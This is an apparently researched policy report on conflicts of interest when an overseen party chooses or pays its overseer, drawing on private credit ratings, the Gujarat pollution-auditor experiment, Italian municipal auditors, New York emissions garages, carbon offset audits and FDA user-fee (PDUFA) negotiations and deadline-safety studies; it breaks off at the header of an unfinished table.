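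US life insurers' privately rated holdings grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion, or 12% of their bond portfolios, according to a Columbia Business School study by Li, Oh and Ricciardi described in Institutional Investor. Such investments made up 9.7% of the bonds life insurers acquired in one quarter (S&P Global, 2026). Small and mid-sized agencies, including Egan-Jones and KBRA, issue more than 80% of the private ratings insurers use, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025).

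The NAIC's analysts compared private ratings with their own office's assessments for 109 securities that had moved to private ratings by 2023. The private ratings averaged 2.74 notches higher, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*. The gap was 3.01 notches for smaller agencies and 1.9 for larger ones. Rating agencies dispute the figures. The sample may also exaggerate the usual gap, since an insurer has most reason to seek a private rating when it expects a better grade than the NAIC's office gave.

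Li, Oh and Ricciardi looked at losses and concluded that private ratings systematically understate risk, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*. KBRA's *Private Credit* reports the study's finding that privately rated bonds later suffered impairments, or losses in value, at a higher rate than comparable bonds with public ratings. KBRA, which sells private ratings and so has an interest in the answer, questions the study's methods.

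In *Market Knows Best*, Drexler and Polacek (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago separated default risk from the difficulty of selling a bond, which also raises the yield on private debt. They too found additional risk in privately rated bonds. After regulators proposed new capital charges, the life insurers with the most to lose sharply increased their use of private ratings. Drexler and Polacek describe private ratings as disclosed only to the investor who pays for them, so having investors pay instead of issuers would not remove this conflict of interest.

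In August 2024 the NAIC gave its valuation office the power to challenge ratings it considers unreasonable. The power was due to take effect in January 2026 but was delayed. It was operational by that summer, according to NAIC (2026) minutes. PwC, the NAIC's adviser, told regulators that the NAIC still had no formal process for checking whether the same grade from different agencies means the same risk.

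### Changing the payer, or the choice

Lucas (2023) argues in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* that removing the issuer's incentive would not by itself make ratings more accurate. The evidence on insurers supports that view where capital rules reward a high rating. Under a better arrangement, the payer would have no stake in the rating, and no one with a stake would choose the agency. Even then, an agency that sold the issuer other services would have a reason to please it.

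Reforms since the financial crisis have mostly left issuers choosing and paying their own rating agencies. Under the SEC's Rule 17g-5, an issuer that hires an agency to rate a structured product must give other recognized agencies the same data so that they can publish unsolicited ratings, but nobody has to pay them to do so. The rule also forbids an agency from rating a product it helped design, though Baghai and Becker note that such help is hard to distinguish from the ordinary feedback an issuer gets during the rating process.

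The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law after the crisis, also removed protections that shielded agencies from lawsuits over faulty ratings. The SEC then in effect restored them, according to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In 2013 the European Union went further in limiting issuers' choice of agency by requiring some issuers to change agencies every four years, but only for structured products backed by other structured products.

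The most direct attempt to stop issuers from choosing their rating agency was in the Senate's version of Dodd-Frank. Issuers of structured products would still have paid for their first rating, but a board would have assigned the agency. Congress replaced this plan with a requirement that the SEC study it, and the SEC never put it into effect.

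## An experiment that changed who chose and paid auditors

The Senate's plan to have a board assign rating agencies never took effect, but economists have tested a similar arrangement in another industry. In 2009 and 2010, working with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, they took the choice of auditor away from a randomly chosen half of a group of factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

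Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Most of these plants hire and pay a private audit firm, which visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the regulator. The written rules looked strict. Auditors needed scientific degrees and a new certificate every two years, which they could lose for filing false reports. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could close a plant that filed no audit and cut off its water and electricity.

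Low prices were a sign that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. An auditor could hardly charge so little without skipping measurements, and a plant that only wanted a clean report had no reason to pay for them. The regulator considered the audits useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

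### How back-checks exposed false reports

The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed a private audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw placed 233 of them under new rules, while the other 240, the control group, kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

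A plant's emissions vary from day to day, so a single back-check can't prove that an auditor lied. But honest readings should be above the back-checks about as often as below them. If auditors' readings are lower on average, and rarely exceed the legal limit while the back-checks often do, chance is a poor explanation. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some control plants, without warning the auditors or giving the regulator the results.

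In the control group, auditors' readings bunched just under the limit. For particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, and 7% were over it. In the back-checks, only 19% of readings fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit. The back-checks therefore ruled out two innocent explanations for the bunching: that plants were cleaning up just enough to comply, and that the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet.

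| Result at the end of the second year | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checked particulate readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of auditors' readings showing compliance over back-checks, all pollutants | 28.8 percentage points | 5.4 points |
| Average understatement of pollution, all pollutants | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 |

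In the control group, 44% of back-check readings across all pollutants were over the limit, but auditors reported only about 16% of readings as over the limit, so they left out nearly two-thirds of the violations. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 81%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. This difference within firms can't be explained by more honest firms joining the new system. A firm might have sent its most careful team to the plants where it expected back-checks, but that would also be a response to the rules.

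### The dirtiest plants cut their pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups, including those that had never filed an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from plants far above them. Those plants probably cut pollution most because an accurate report put them at the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases in which a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases in which pollution was over ten times the limit. The estimated reduction also depends partly on a few extremely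 dirty control plants. It falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were real.

The researchers also tested doubling government inspections from two to four a year. This led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report to the study's funder. The preliminary estimate, a reduction of about 0.1 standard deviations, is too imprecise to rule out an effect.

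### Payment was only one part of the change

The experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much they paid, and whether anyone checked the readings. These changes worked in combination, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they argue that some would have failed alone. If a central pool had paid but plants had still picked their auditors, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still have won business. If the regulator had only raised the fee, auditors could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plant.

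Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the usual price. For the average auditor, honest work under the new rules may have been less profitable than a fabricated report under the old ones.

The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, which helps somewhat to separate its effect from theirs. Auditors were already reporting higher pollution in the first year, so the bonus can't explain the whole effect. When it began, their reported readings rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because the researchers didn't randomize the bonus separately. They also showed auditors their first-year accuracy scores and drew new assignments for the second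 year, either of which might have contributed to the rise. The 81% reduction in false reports measures the effect of the whole package, including the bonus, because the control plants had no back-checks until late in the second year.

Some evidence suggests that checking also helped by itself. After a back-check at one of their control plants, auditors reported more accurately at other control plants, even though those plants still chose and paid them. Duflo and colleagues treat this result as tentative.

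An experiment would need four groups to separate the effect of who chooses the auditor from the effect of who pays. Either the plant or the regulator would choose the auditor, and either the plant or a central pool would pay. Nobody has run this experiment on the Gujarat audits, but a reform in Italy came close to changing only who chose the auditors.

### Italian mayors lost the choice of auditor

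Italian municipalities must have professional auditors review their budgets. Until 2011, the mayor's majority on the council chose them. The national government then ordered a random draw from a list of qualified accountants, but municipalities continued to set the fee within a narrow national range. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, studied 5,603 municipalities from 2007 to 2015. Each switched to the random draw when its current auditor's three-year term ended, so she could compare those that had switched with those still waiting.

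After the switch, municipalities' net budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. They didn't cut spending, but their revenue from the local property tax rose by more than 20%, mainly because they taxed property that had previously escaped the tax. The law let larger municipalities draw only auditors with municipal experience, and they improved too, so auditors new to municipal work can't account for all of the change.

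The reform also cut the share of auditors who served a second term from 57% to 1%. Vannutelli found suggestive evidence that municipalities improved more if the last auditor they chose had been in a first term and could still hope for a second. Selection may therefore matter largely because auditors want to be rehired. However, she measured budget results and had no equivalent of the back-checks to show whether the audits themselves became more accurate.

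Random assignment may bring in auditors with less expertise. In a later summary of the study, Vannutelli reports larger gains where the auditors were more expert, which suggests a trade-off between independence and expertise. For financial audits, where a new auditor needs time to learn the client's books, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

### Garages that compete for drivers

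In New York, garages that test vehicle emissions can lose customers by failing cars, even though the state fixes the test fee. Drivers must have their cars tested and may choose any licensed garage. The fee is about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, whether the car passes or fails. But most garages also sell repairs, and drivers who fail a test are 11% less likely to return the next year.

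In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analyzed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. With each additional rival garage within 0.2 miles, the chance that a car passed rose by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after they accounted for the car's model, age, mileage and neighborhood. Since 7% of cars fail, this is roughly one extra pass for every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

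Garages might cluster in areas with better-kept cars, so comparisons within the data are the most useful evidence. Pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby garages at the 442 sites that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose. Elsewhere, the rise in pass rates was concentrated in cars built before 2001, whose test results mechanics could fake more easily. New garages, which needed to win customers, responded more strongly to rivals than established ones did.

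These results support the experiment's finding that an overseer becomes more lenient when the client can take its business elsewhere. They also show that a fixed fee alone does not prevent this. The effect is much smaller than in Gujarat, but Bennett and colleagues measured what happens when one more competitor is added, while the experiment removed the client's choice entirely and added checks. New York did check its garages, carrying out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits and revoking 66 licenses in 2010.

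Vehicle tests can also produce suspicious results near the limit, as the audits in Gujarat did. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that the number of readings dropped sharply at the point where a car would fail. When the limit was tightened, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

### Carbon offsets are harder to check

A company can offset its emissions by buying carbon credits, which fund projects that reduce emissions elsewhere, for example by protecting a forest. A project's developer hires an auditor to confirm the project's plans and, later, its results. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Offsetting Accountability* (2025), the same auditor may do both, which gives it a reason to defend its earlier approval.

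Giles and Coglianese (2025) argue that relying on carbon credit auditors is a mistake, since more than 80% of issued credits might not reflect real reductions. One auditor accepted a forest project's claim of zero fire risk after seeing unattended fires on the site, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Flawed third-party audits undermine the credibility of carbon offset markets*. Slashdot's *More Than Half of Carbon Credit Auditors Have Signed Off on 'Overclaimed'* reports that more than half of currently certified auditors have approved projects that researchers later found to overstate their benefits.

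The audits clearly failed to stop bad credits, but this is weak evidence that payment was the cause. A project needs an auditor's approval to get credits, so auditors must have approved every project that received too many, even if they rejected most bad projects. To test whether payment was the cause, researchers would need to know how many projects auditors turned down, or how auditors hired by someone else would have judged the same projects.

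Verra, a large registry that issues carbon credits, defends the system in *Beyond the Headlines* by noting that the party seeking certification usually pays for the audit, and asks who else would. The Gujarat experiment paid auditors from a central pool, but the money came from research funds, so it didn't test whether plants would accept a levy. Verra would also have a conflict of interest if it chose the auditors, because its fees depend on the number of credits, as Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) explains. New United Nations standards for carbon credits require auditors to analyze threats to their impartiality but still let developers choose and pay them, according to the climate news outlet Drilled.

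Even with a pool, back-checks would be harder for forest-protection projects. An engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions, but nobody can observe how much of a forest would have disappeared without the project. A second auditor could only review the first one's assumptions, and two honest auditors might disagree widely.

### Auditors with a reputation to protect

Gujarat's auditors competed mostly on price, and the regulator gave their reports little attention, so they had little to gain from a reputation for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in more concentrated markets have better incentives, and they cite some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat. Some of the largest carbon auditors, such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, are international companies with much more to lose from a scandal.

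Reputation helps only if someone who values accuracy can notice mistakes and influence who gets hired. The large credit rating agencies had valuable reputations and still favored clients. A reform like Gujarat's would probably achieve less where auditors already report fairly accurately, since there would be fewer false reports to eliminate. The experiment lasted only two years, and the reform's effect might weaken over a longer period if back-checkers started colluding with the auditors they check.

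## How drug companies negotiate and pay FDA user fees

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It can't seek a more lenient regulator, as a bond issuer can seek a more generous rating agency. But every five years, the industry's trade associations negotiate an agreement with the FDA on how much companies will pay toward drug review and what the agency will do in return. Congress created this arrangement in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) and has renewed it six times.

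### Why the industry agreed to pay

In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug application, and 70% of new medicines won approval in another country first, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The agency had too few reviewers, and Congress was reluctant to pay for more.

The AIDS epidemic turned these delays into a public controversy. In October 1988, about a thousand activists gathered outside the FDA's headquarters in Maryland to demand faster access to experimental treatments. Drug companies wanted faster reviews too, because a long review left them less time to sell a drug under patent.

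Drug companies had resisted user fees for years because they expected Congress to cut the FDA's public funding by the same amount, which would leave them paying for the same slow reviews. They agreed in 1992 because the fees would add to public funding, the FDA could spend them only on drug review, and the agency would commit to deadlines. The law would also expire after five years, so the industry could withdraw its support if reviews stayed slow.

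The median approval time is now 12 months for standard applications and eight for priority ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce credits the act for the improvement, but it compares today's median with an average from 1992. Reviews have become much faster, but this comparison probably overstates the change, because a few very slow reviews raise an average much more than a median.

### What companies pay now

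A company pays an application fee when it asks the FDA to approve a drug, and an annual program fee for each prescription product it already sells. In fiscal 2026 the application fee was about $4.7 million, or half that if the application needed no clinical data, and the program fee was about $442,000. The American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, says application fees support the intensive work of reviewing a new drug. Program fees pay for continuing work such as label changes and checks on safety signals.

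Each year the FDA starts from a revenue target fixed by law and adjusts it for inflation, expected workload and the size of its cash reserve. Application fees must raise 20% of the total and program fees 80%. To set each fee, the agency divides these sums by the number of applications and products it expects. As with reactor fees, another payer lowers everyone's share without increasing the budget, so approving a drug brings the FDA no extra money that year.

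A provision called the appropriations trigger stops Congress from replacing public money with fees. The FDA can collect and spend the fees only if its public funding and the amount it spends from that funding on drug review both stay at or above their 1997 levels, adjusted for inflation.

In recent years, user fees of all kinds have supplied about two-thirds of the FDA's budget for human drugs and a little under half of its total budget. The total includes fees from makers of generic drugs, medical devices and other products, some of whom negotiate under similar laws.

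### How the bargain grew

In return for the fees, the FDA commits to review goals for the next five years, which it agrees on with industry and lists in a commitment letter. Under the first letter, the FDA aimed by 1997 to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications within six. Acting on an application means issuing a decision, which can be a complete response letter that declines approval and explains what the company must fix.

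The 1997 renewal shortened the goal for standard reviews to 10 months. The 2012 renewal allowed more time for most novel drugs by starting the clock after a 60-day initial check. It also had the FDA meet with the company during the review to discuss problems. Including the 60 days, the goals are now 12 months for standard reviews and eight for priority reviews, the same as today's median approval times.

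Congress has also widened what the FDA can spend the fees on. At first the agency could use them to review drugs before approval, but not to look for harm afterward. The 2002 renewal allowed some safety work for two years after approval, or three for certain riskier drugs. Congress removed the time limit in 2007, three years after Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because of heart risks. For the program's first 15 years, the fees did much more to speed up approvals than to monitor drugs already in use.

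The letter for 2023–2027 is 71 pages long, according to AgencyIQ's *Understanding the nuts and bolts of the reauthorization process for PDUFA VIII*. It includes hiring goals, pilot programs and a list of guidance documents that the FDA promises to publish. The agreement used to be about deadlines, but it is now closer to a five-year work plan for the agency's drug reviewers.

### How the latest renewal proceeded

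The current law expires on September 30, 2027. Its proposed successor, PDUFA VIII, would cover fiscal years 2028 to 2032. The FDA opened the process with a public meeting on July 14, 2025, and began closed talks with industry that November, according to the FDA's *PDUFA VIII*. A steering committee handled the most contentious questions and left details to subgroups on finance, manufacturing, safety monitoring and other subjects.

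Two trade associations, PhRMA and the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), led the industry's side of the talks. Their delegations included employees of Pfizer, Eli Lilly and Amgen. A third association represented makers of consumer medicines. By law, the FDA must publish minutes, which summarize the main offers, but the associations review the drafts first. At the opening session they asked for more time to review them, according to minutes from the FDA (2025).

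The FDA and the drug industry needed 127 negotiating sessions, according to Orelli (2026) in *BIO 2026*. Over the same period, the FDA held seven meetings with patient and consumer groups. It told industry what these groups had said, but the groups did not negotiate the terms.

Negotiators finished on May 15, 2026. Both sides then had to ratify the agreement, and the health department and the White House budget office had to clear it. The FDA released the proposed commitment letter in mid-August, held a public meeting on September 16 and took written comments until October 16. After considering the comments, it must put the package through clearance again and send it to Congress by January 15, 2027.

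This deal is more modest than earlier ones. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, calls it the first in thirty years to get shorter and cheaper and to provide for less hiring. Eglovitch (2026), in *PDUFA VIII*, reports that the goals for reviewing new drugs are the same as in the current letter.

Congress has not yet renewed the law. Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, but a senior FDA official said the result was unlikely to affect the renewal, according to *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

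### A $10 million penalty becomes a $2 million discount

The FDA made the most contested proposal on November 6, 2025. The Trump administration wanted companies to run more of their early research in the United States, and the FDA proposed using fees to encourage this. The application fee would be lower for companies that ran their Phase 1 trials, the first tests of a drug in people, in the United States and higher for companies that ran them elsewhere. Companies that ran them elsewhere would also owe annual fees from the time they asked the FDA for permission to test the drug in people, according to the FDA's minutes.

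Industry representatives replied a week later that companies went abroad because early trials there were faster, cheaper and simpler. They also pointed out that 90% of drugs fail before a company applies for approval, so for most drugs the application fee would never matter. The annual fees would have avoided that problem, but only by charging companies for drugs that later failed, which would have burdened small firms most.

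The FDA had dropped the annual fees by February 12, 2026, according to its minutes (FDA, 2026). Industry negotiators then asked whether a large gap between the two application fees might legally be a tax. Two weeks later, the minutes show, they called a threefold gap "excessively punitive" and made a counteroffer under which companies would pay half the normal fee for drugs with domestic Phase 1 trials and never more than the normal fee for any drug. The agency accepted the principle of the counteroffer on March 5.

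BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) puts the original penalty at $10 million and the discount at $2 million. The concession was large, but the discount may do little to change where companies test drugs. If only one drug in ten reaches an application, a $2 million discount is worth about $200,000 on average to a company choosing where to run its first trial, and the company would wait years for it. The trial must also start after October 1, 2027. Drugs usually take more than five years from first trial to application, so few would qualify before the deal expires in 2032.

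The discount could raise fees for companies that don't receive it, because the FDA must collect the same total from application fees. If half of the applications that would otherwise be charged the full fee qualified for the discount, that fee would have to rise by a third. Companies that tested their drugs abroad would then still pay a penalty, but a smaller one than the FDA first proposed.

### What industry can and cannot trade for

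The minutes and Al-Faruque (2026), in *PDUFA VIII*, show how other proposals fared.

| Proposal | Who wanted it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Faster review of requests to begin human trials | Industry | The FDA refused to negotiate over it |
| A fee the first time the maker of a rare-disease drug seeks approval for a more common condition | FDA | Industry asked for half the full application fee, and the FDA agreed |
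| Fee waivers for small businesses only if they are based in the United States | FDA | The FDA kept it in the August proposal |
| A smaller cash reserve, of nine to 11 weeks | Industry | The FDA refused in March and held to 10 to 12 weeks |
| A rule that certain reserved funds pay only for hiring and keeping drug-review staff | Industry | The FDA agreed |

Drug companies bargain mostly over the service they receive from the FDA. Under the August letter, a company could meet the agency to discuss its factories before applying, and again after an inspection to discuss any faults. If the FDA declined to meet a company face to face, it would have to explain why a written answer was enough. Companies also want the agency to have enough staff. *FDA Releases Draft GDUFA, PDUFA Commitment Letters* (Brossi, Werner and Klock, 2026) notes that the letter cites high attrition among FDA staff and commits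 the agency to regular updates on staffing.

The FDA also controlled much of the agenda. It brought the administration's industrial policy into the talks, then refused to discuss faster reviews of requests to begin human trials, which companies said would bring more trials to the United States. The FDA said the proposal was outside the scope of the fee negotiations. An agency that simply did what the companies paying its fees wanted would probably have agreed to it.

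Industry cannot negotiate for the approval of a particular drug. The company owes the application fee whatever the FDA decides, and the goals cover only the timing of the decision. But negotiations over process can come close to influencing outcomes, as the dispute about complete responses shows. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that the FDA sends too many complete responses for drugs that could ultimately win approval. The August letter provides for an outside assessment meant partly to reduce avoidable complete responses.

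Reducing the number of complete responses, which are FDA decisions not to approve an application in its current form, can be harmless. Manufacturing problems are a leading cause, and a company that hears about a faulty production line early can repair it before the deadline. A numerical target would be more worrying, because reviewers could meet it by accepting weaker evidence. At a meeting in April 2026, patient and consumer groups asked whether the FDA had a particular percentage in mind, and the FDA's minutes record no answer. The agency had told industry negotiators the previous November that it saw no sustained trend since 2008 in the share of applications that received complete responses.

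### Who gains from the five-year deadline

Thousands of FDA jobs depend on the user fee programs, according to Pink Sheet's *Don’t Expect Abandonment Of US FDA User Fee Programs If They Sunset*. If Congress let the law lapse, the FDA could not collect new drug fees and would have to rely on its reserve and public funding. The size of the reserve therefore affects how long the agency could operate without new fees. The FDA refused to shrink the reserve, warning that a shortfall in fees might coincide with a government shutdown.

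No single company can use the renewal deadline to threaten the FDA, since each must pay if it wants to sell drugs. The industry as a group has more power, because Congress is more likely to pass a renewal quickly if the companies that will pay support it. But a lapse would also slow the review of those companies' own drugs, so both sides have a strong reason to settle. The FDA also has reason to keep the industry's support for the next round of negotiations.

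Congress may gain the most from the deadline. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) observes that Congress can use a renewal bill to legislate on almost anything within the FDA's jurisdiction. Members can attach proposals that might fail alone, because few colleagues want to be blamed for stopping drug reviews. Hobbs, writing after the November elections, reports that companies worry about drug-pricing legislation under a Democratic Congress. In 2022 the president signed the renewal on September 30, the last day before the old law expired.

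### Whether the payers should negotiate the goals

Supporters of the process argue that it gives the FDA steady funding and makes the agency accountable for how it uses the money. American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII* (2026) describes the traditional bargain as stable funding in exchange for predictable, science-based commitments. Supporters also say that companies know where reviews get stuck, which helps the FDA choose useful goals. Congress has the final say and can change a deal it dislikes.

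Critics object to drug companies helping to write the goals. The patient and consumer groups got an overview of the deal in April, when FDA staff said the negotiations were nearly complete. Some told the agency that the deal had no measures of public health, such as whether the fees were producing safer drugs. Others objected that independent researchers could not attend the planned meetings between the FDA and industry about Sentinel, the agency's system for monitoring the safety of medical products. Industry had made a counterproposal on safety monitoring during the talks, so companies had a direct say in plans for monitoring their own products.

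Public comment is a weak substitute for taking part in the negotiations. The American Action Forum, which broadly favors the process, expects that comments will not lead to changes in the agreement, though they may influence the debate in Congress. In May the groups also asked whether the FDA would publish its proposed changes to the law along with the commitment letter, since the letter doesn't include the fee changes. According to the FDA's minutes, the agency agreed to consider this but said it would depart from past practice. Negotiators from BIO and PhRMA were scheduled to present the recommendations alongside FDA officials at the September meeting.

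Grace Graham, an FDA deputy commissioner, echoed Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s criticism of the fees and called for reform to ensure public trust, according to Citeline's *Debate On FDA User Fee Reauthorization Begins To Take Shape*. Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman, defended the fees as effective. BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table* (2025) reports that by November 2025 the administration appeared to have set aside its concerns and was using the negotiations to pursue its own priorities.

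The number of sessions somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, since many dealt with technical matters such as deadlines for manufacturing changes. The letter's content is better evidence, because it gives companies new meetings and explanations, while the deal presented to the groups in April left out the health measures they had requested. This suggests that the negotiations influence what the FDA works on, even if they don't influence its decision on any one drug. This evidence doesn't show whether the negotiations affect drug safety.

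Congress could reduce that influence without ending the fees. It could keep them compulsory but write the performance goals itself, after hearing from companies and patients on equal terms. Companies would then no longer negotiate what they get in return for paying.

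## Evidence on user fees, review deadlines and drug safety

The fees that drug companies began paying the FDA in 1992 funded more reviewers and came with deadlines, and they may have made the agency friendlier to the companies that pay. Any of these would speed up approvals, so faster approvals alone can't show that the fees made the FDA more lenient.

If reviews sped up because the FDA had more reviewers, they should have sped up whenever it hired, whether companies or taxpayers paid, and there is no obvious reason why the drugs would be less safe. If deadlines were the cause, approvals should cluster just before the deadline, and any extra harm should come mainly from the drugs approved then. If the FDA became friendlier to companies, it would accept weaker evidence and reject fewer drugs even when it had plenty of time, so the effect should appear in drugs approved at any point in the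 review.

### Hiring and faster reviews

Between 1991 and 2002, the time the FDA took to approve a new drug fell from 24.2 months to 14.2. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, attribute about two-thirds of the fall to the user fee law. Much of the law's effect came before 1997. The shorter review goals in that year's renewal seem to have cut approval times less, perhaps because the FDA had already made the easiest reductions.

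Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied staffing directly, using 843 applications companies submitted from 1977 to 2000. Reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added, and the amount of money for staff appeared to matter much more than its source. Hiring was already shortening reviews several years before the fee law passed, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003). The researchers found no further effect of the law after accounting for staffing.

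The 3.3-month figure can't hold at every level of staffing, however. The FDA's drug center grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005 (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, 2012). At the 3.3-month rate, that growth would have shortened reviews by about 45 months, more than the average review took before the fees.

The effect of new staff on safety also depends on the work they do. In 2006, fees supplied 42.5% of the drug center's budget. According to the National Academies, the center's growth had strengthened its functions unevenly, going largely into shortening reviews and related work, such as meetings with companies.

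### Approvals bunch up before the deadline

Carpenter and colleagues examined whether deadlines changed the timing of decisions, using data on 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the rate at which the agency approved drugs still under review. Before the fee law, the approval rate for priority drugs was lower in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth. After the law introduced a six-month goal, the rate in the sixth month was eight times the rate in the fourth, and it fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth.

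For standard drugs, the peak came in the 12th month when the goal was 12 months, and moved to the 10th when the goal became 10. This shift is hard to explain unless the goals caused the bunching. Once a drug misses its deadline, it can no longer help the FDA meet its target of deciding 90% of applications on time, so the agency has less reason to hurry. The FDA also risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets.

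In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before their deadlines had more safety problems later. The 2012 study covered a longer period and included 337 drugs submitted from 1993 to 2006. It compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs approved earlier or later, adjusting for the disease, the year, priority status, the company's experience and the number of existing treatments.

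Drugs approved just before the deadline had 6.9 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 3.3 times the odds of receiving a boxed warning, the most prominent safety warning on a drug's label. Both estimates are imprecise. The study's standard errors imply 95% ranges of about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals and 1.2 to 8.7 for boxed warnings. These drugs also had more safety alerts, but companies were not significantly more likely to discontinue one of their dosage forms.

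This result is evidence about the negotiated goals, not the fees themselves. The same agency reviewed both groups of drugs under the same fee law, so the existence of fees can't explain why one group did worse. The comparison would also miss any leniency that applied equally to every drug. Fees still matter indirectly, because they give the FDA a reason to meet the goals. But a taxpayer-funded agency might rush in the same way if it faced the same deadlines and a similar penalty for missing them.

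A rushed review can do harm even if the drug deserves approval, because reviewers also decide the dose and the label's warnings. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that they had too little time at the end of a review, when they finish the label. Carpenter and colleagues found that fewer drugs went to a committee of outside advisers before approval once the deadlines were in place. They also found weaker evidence that drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline were especially likely to skip committee review, since this result was statistically significant in only one of two models.

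### The FDA disputes the link to safety

The FDA said in 2008 that it could not reproduce the original figures, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of its drug center, pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. The remaining drugs are therefore an unusual comparison group. Some may have won early approval because their applications were simple and their risks well understood.

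Carpenter and colleagues matched similar drugs to reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out hidden differences. Selection could also have the opposite effect and make approvals just before the deadline look safer, because the most difficult applications may run past the deadline and end up in the comparison group.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli responded that the 2012 study left out obvious confounders and had clear errors in its data. After they corrected the data and added other variables, the link between deadlines and safety was neither robust nor statistically significant.

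Withdrawals are rare, so misclassifying a few drugs can change a study's result. Companies also withdraw drugs that sell badly, so researchers have to decide which withdrawals were for safety reasons. Official bodies have disagreed even about the overall trend. The FDA told GAO that the withdrawal rate had shown no "real" increase since the fee law, according to Pink Sheet's *Rx Approval Times Depend On Amount, Not Source, Of FDA Funds* (2003).

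FDA officials then ran their own test with the agency's internal records, reported in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017). They found that the time between a drug's approval and its review deadline did not predict later boxed warnings or withdrawals. Priority drugs were 3.5 times as likely as others to receive a later boxed warning, but Mezher (2017) notes in *FDA Officials* that doctors accept more risk from drugs for more serious conditions.

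Another study, which Patient Care Online summarizes, did find significantly more safety problems among drugs approved near the deadline. It counted public safety communications as well as boxed warnings and withdrawals, so its analysis included more events.

| Study | Drugs | Later safety events | More events near the deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
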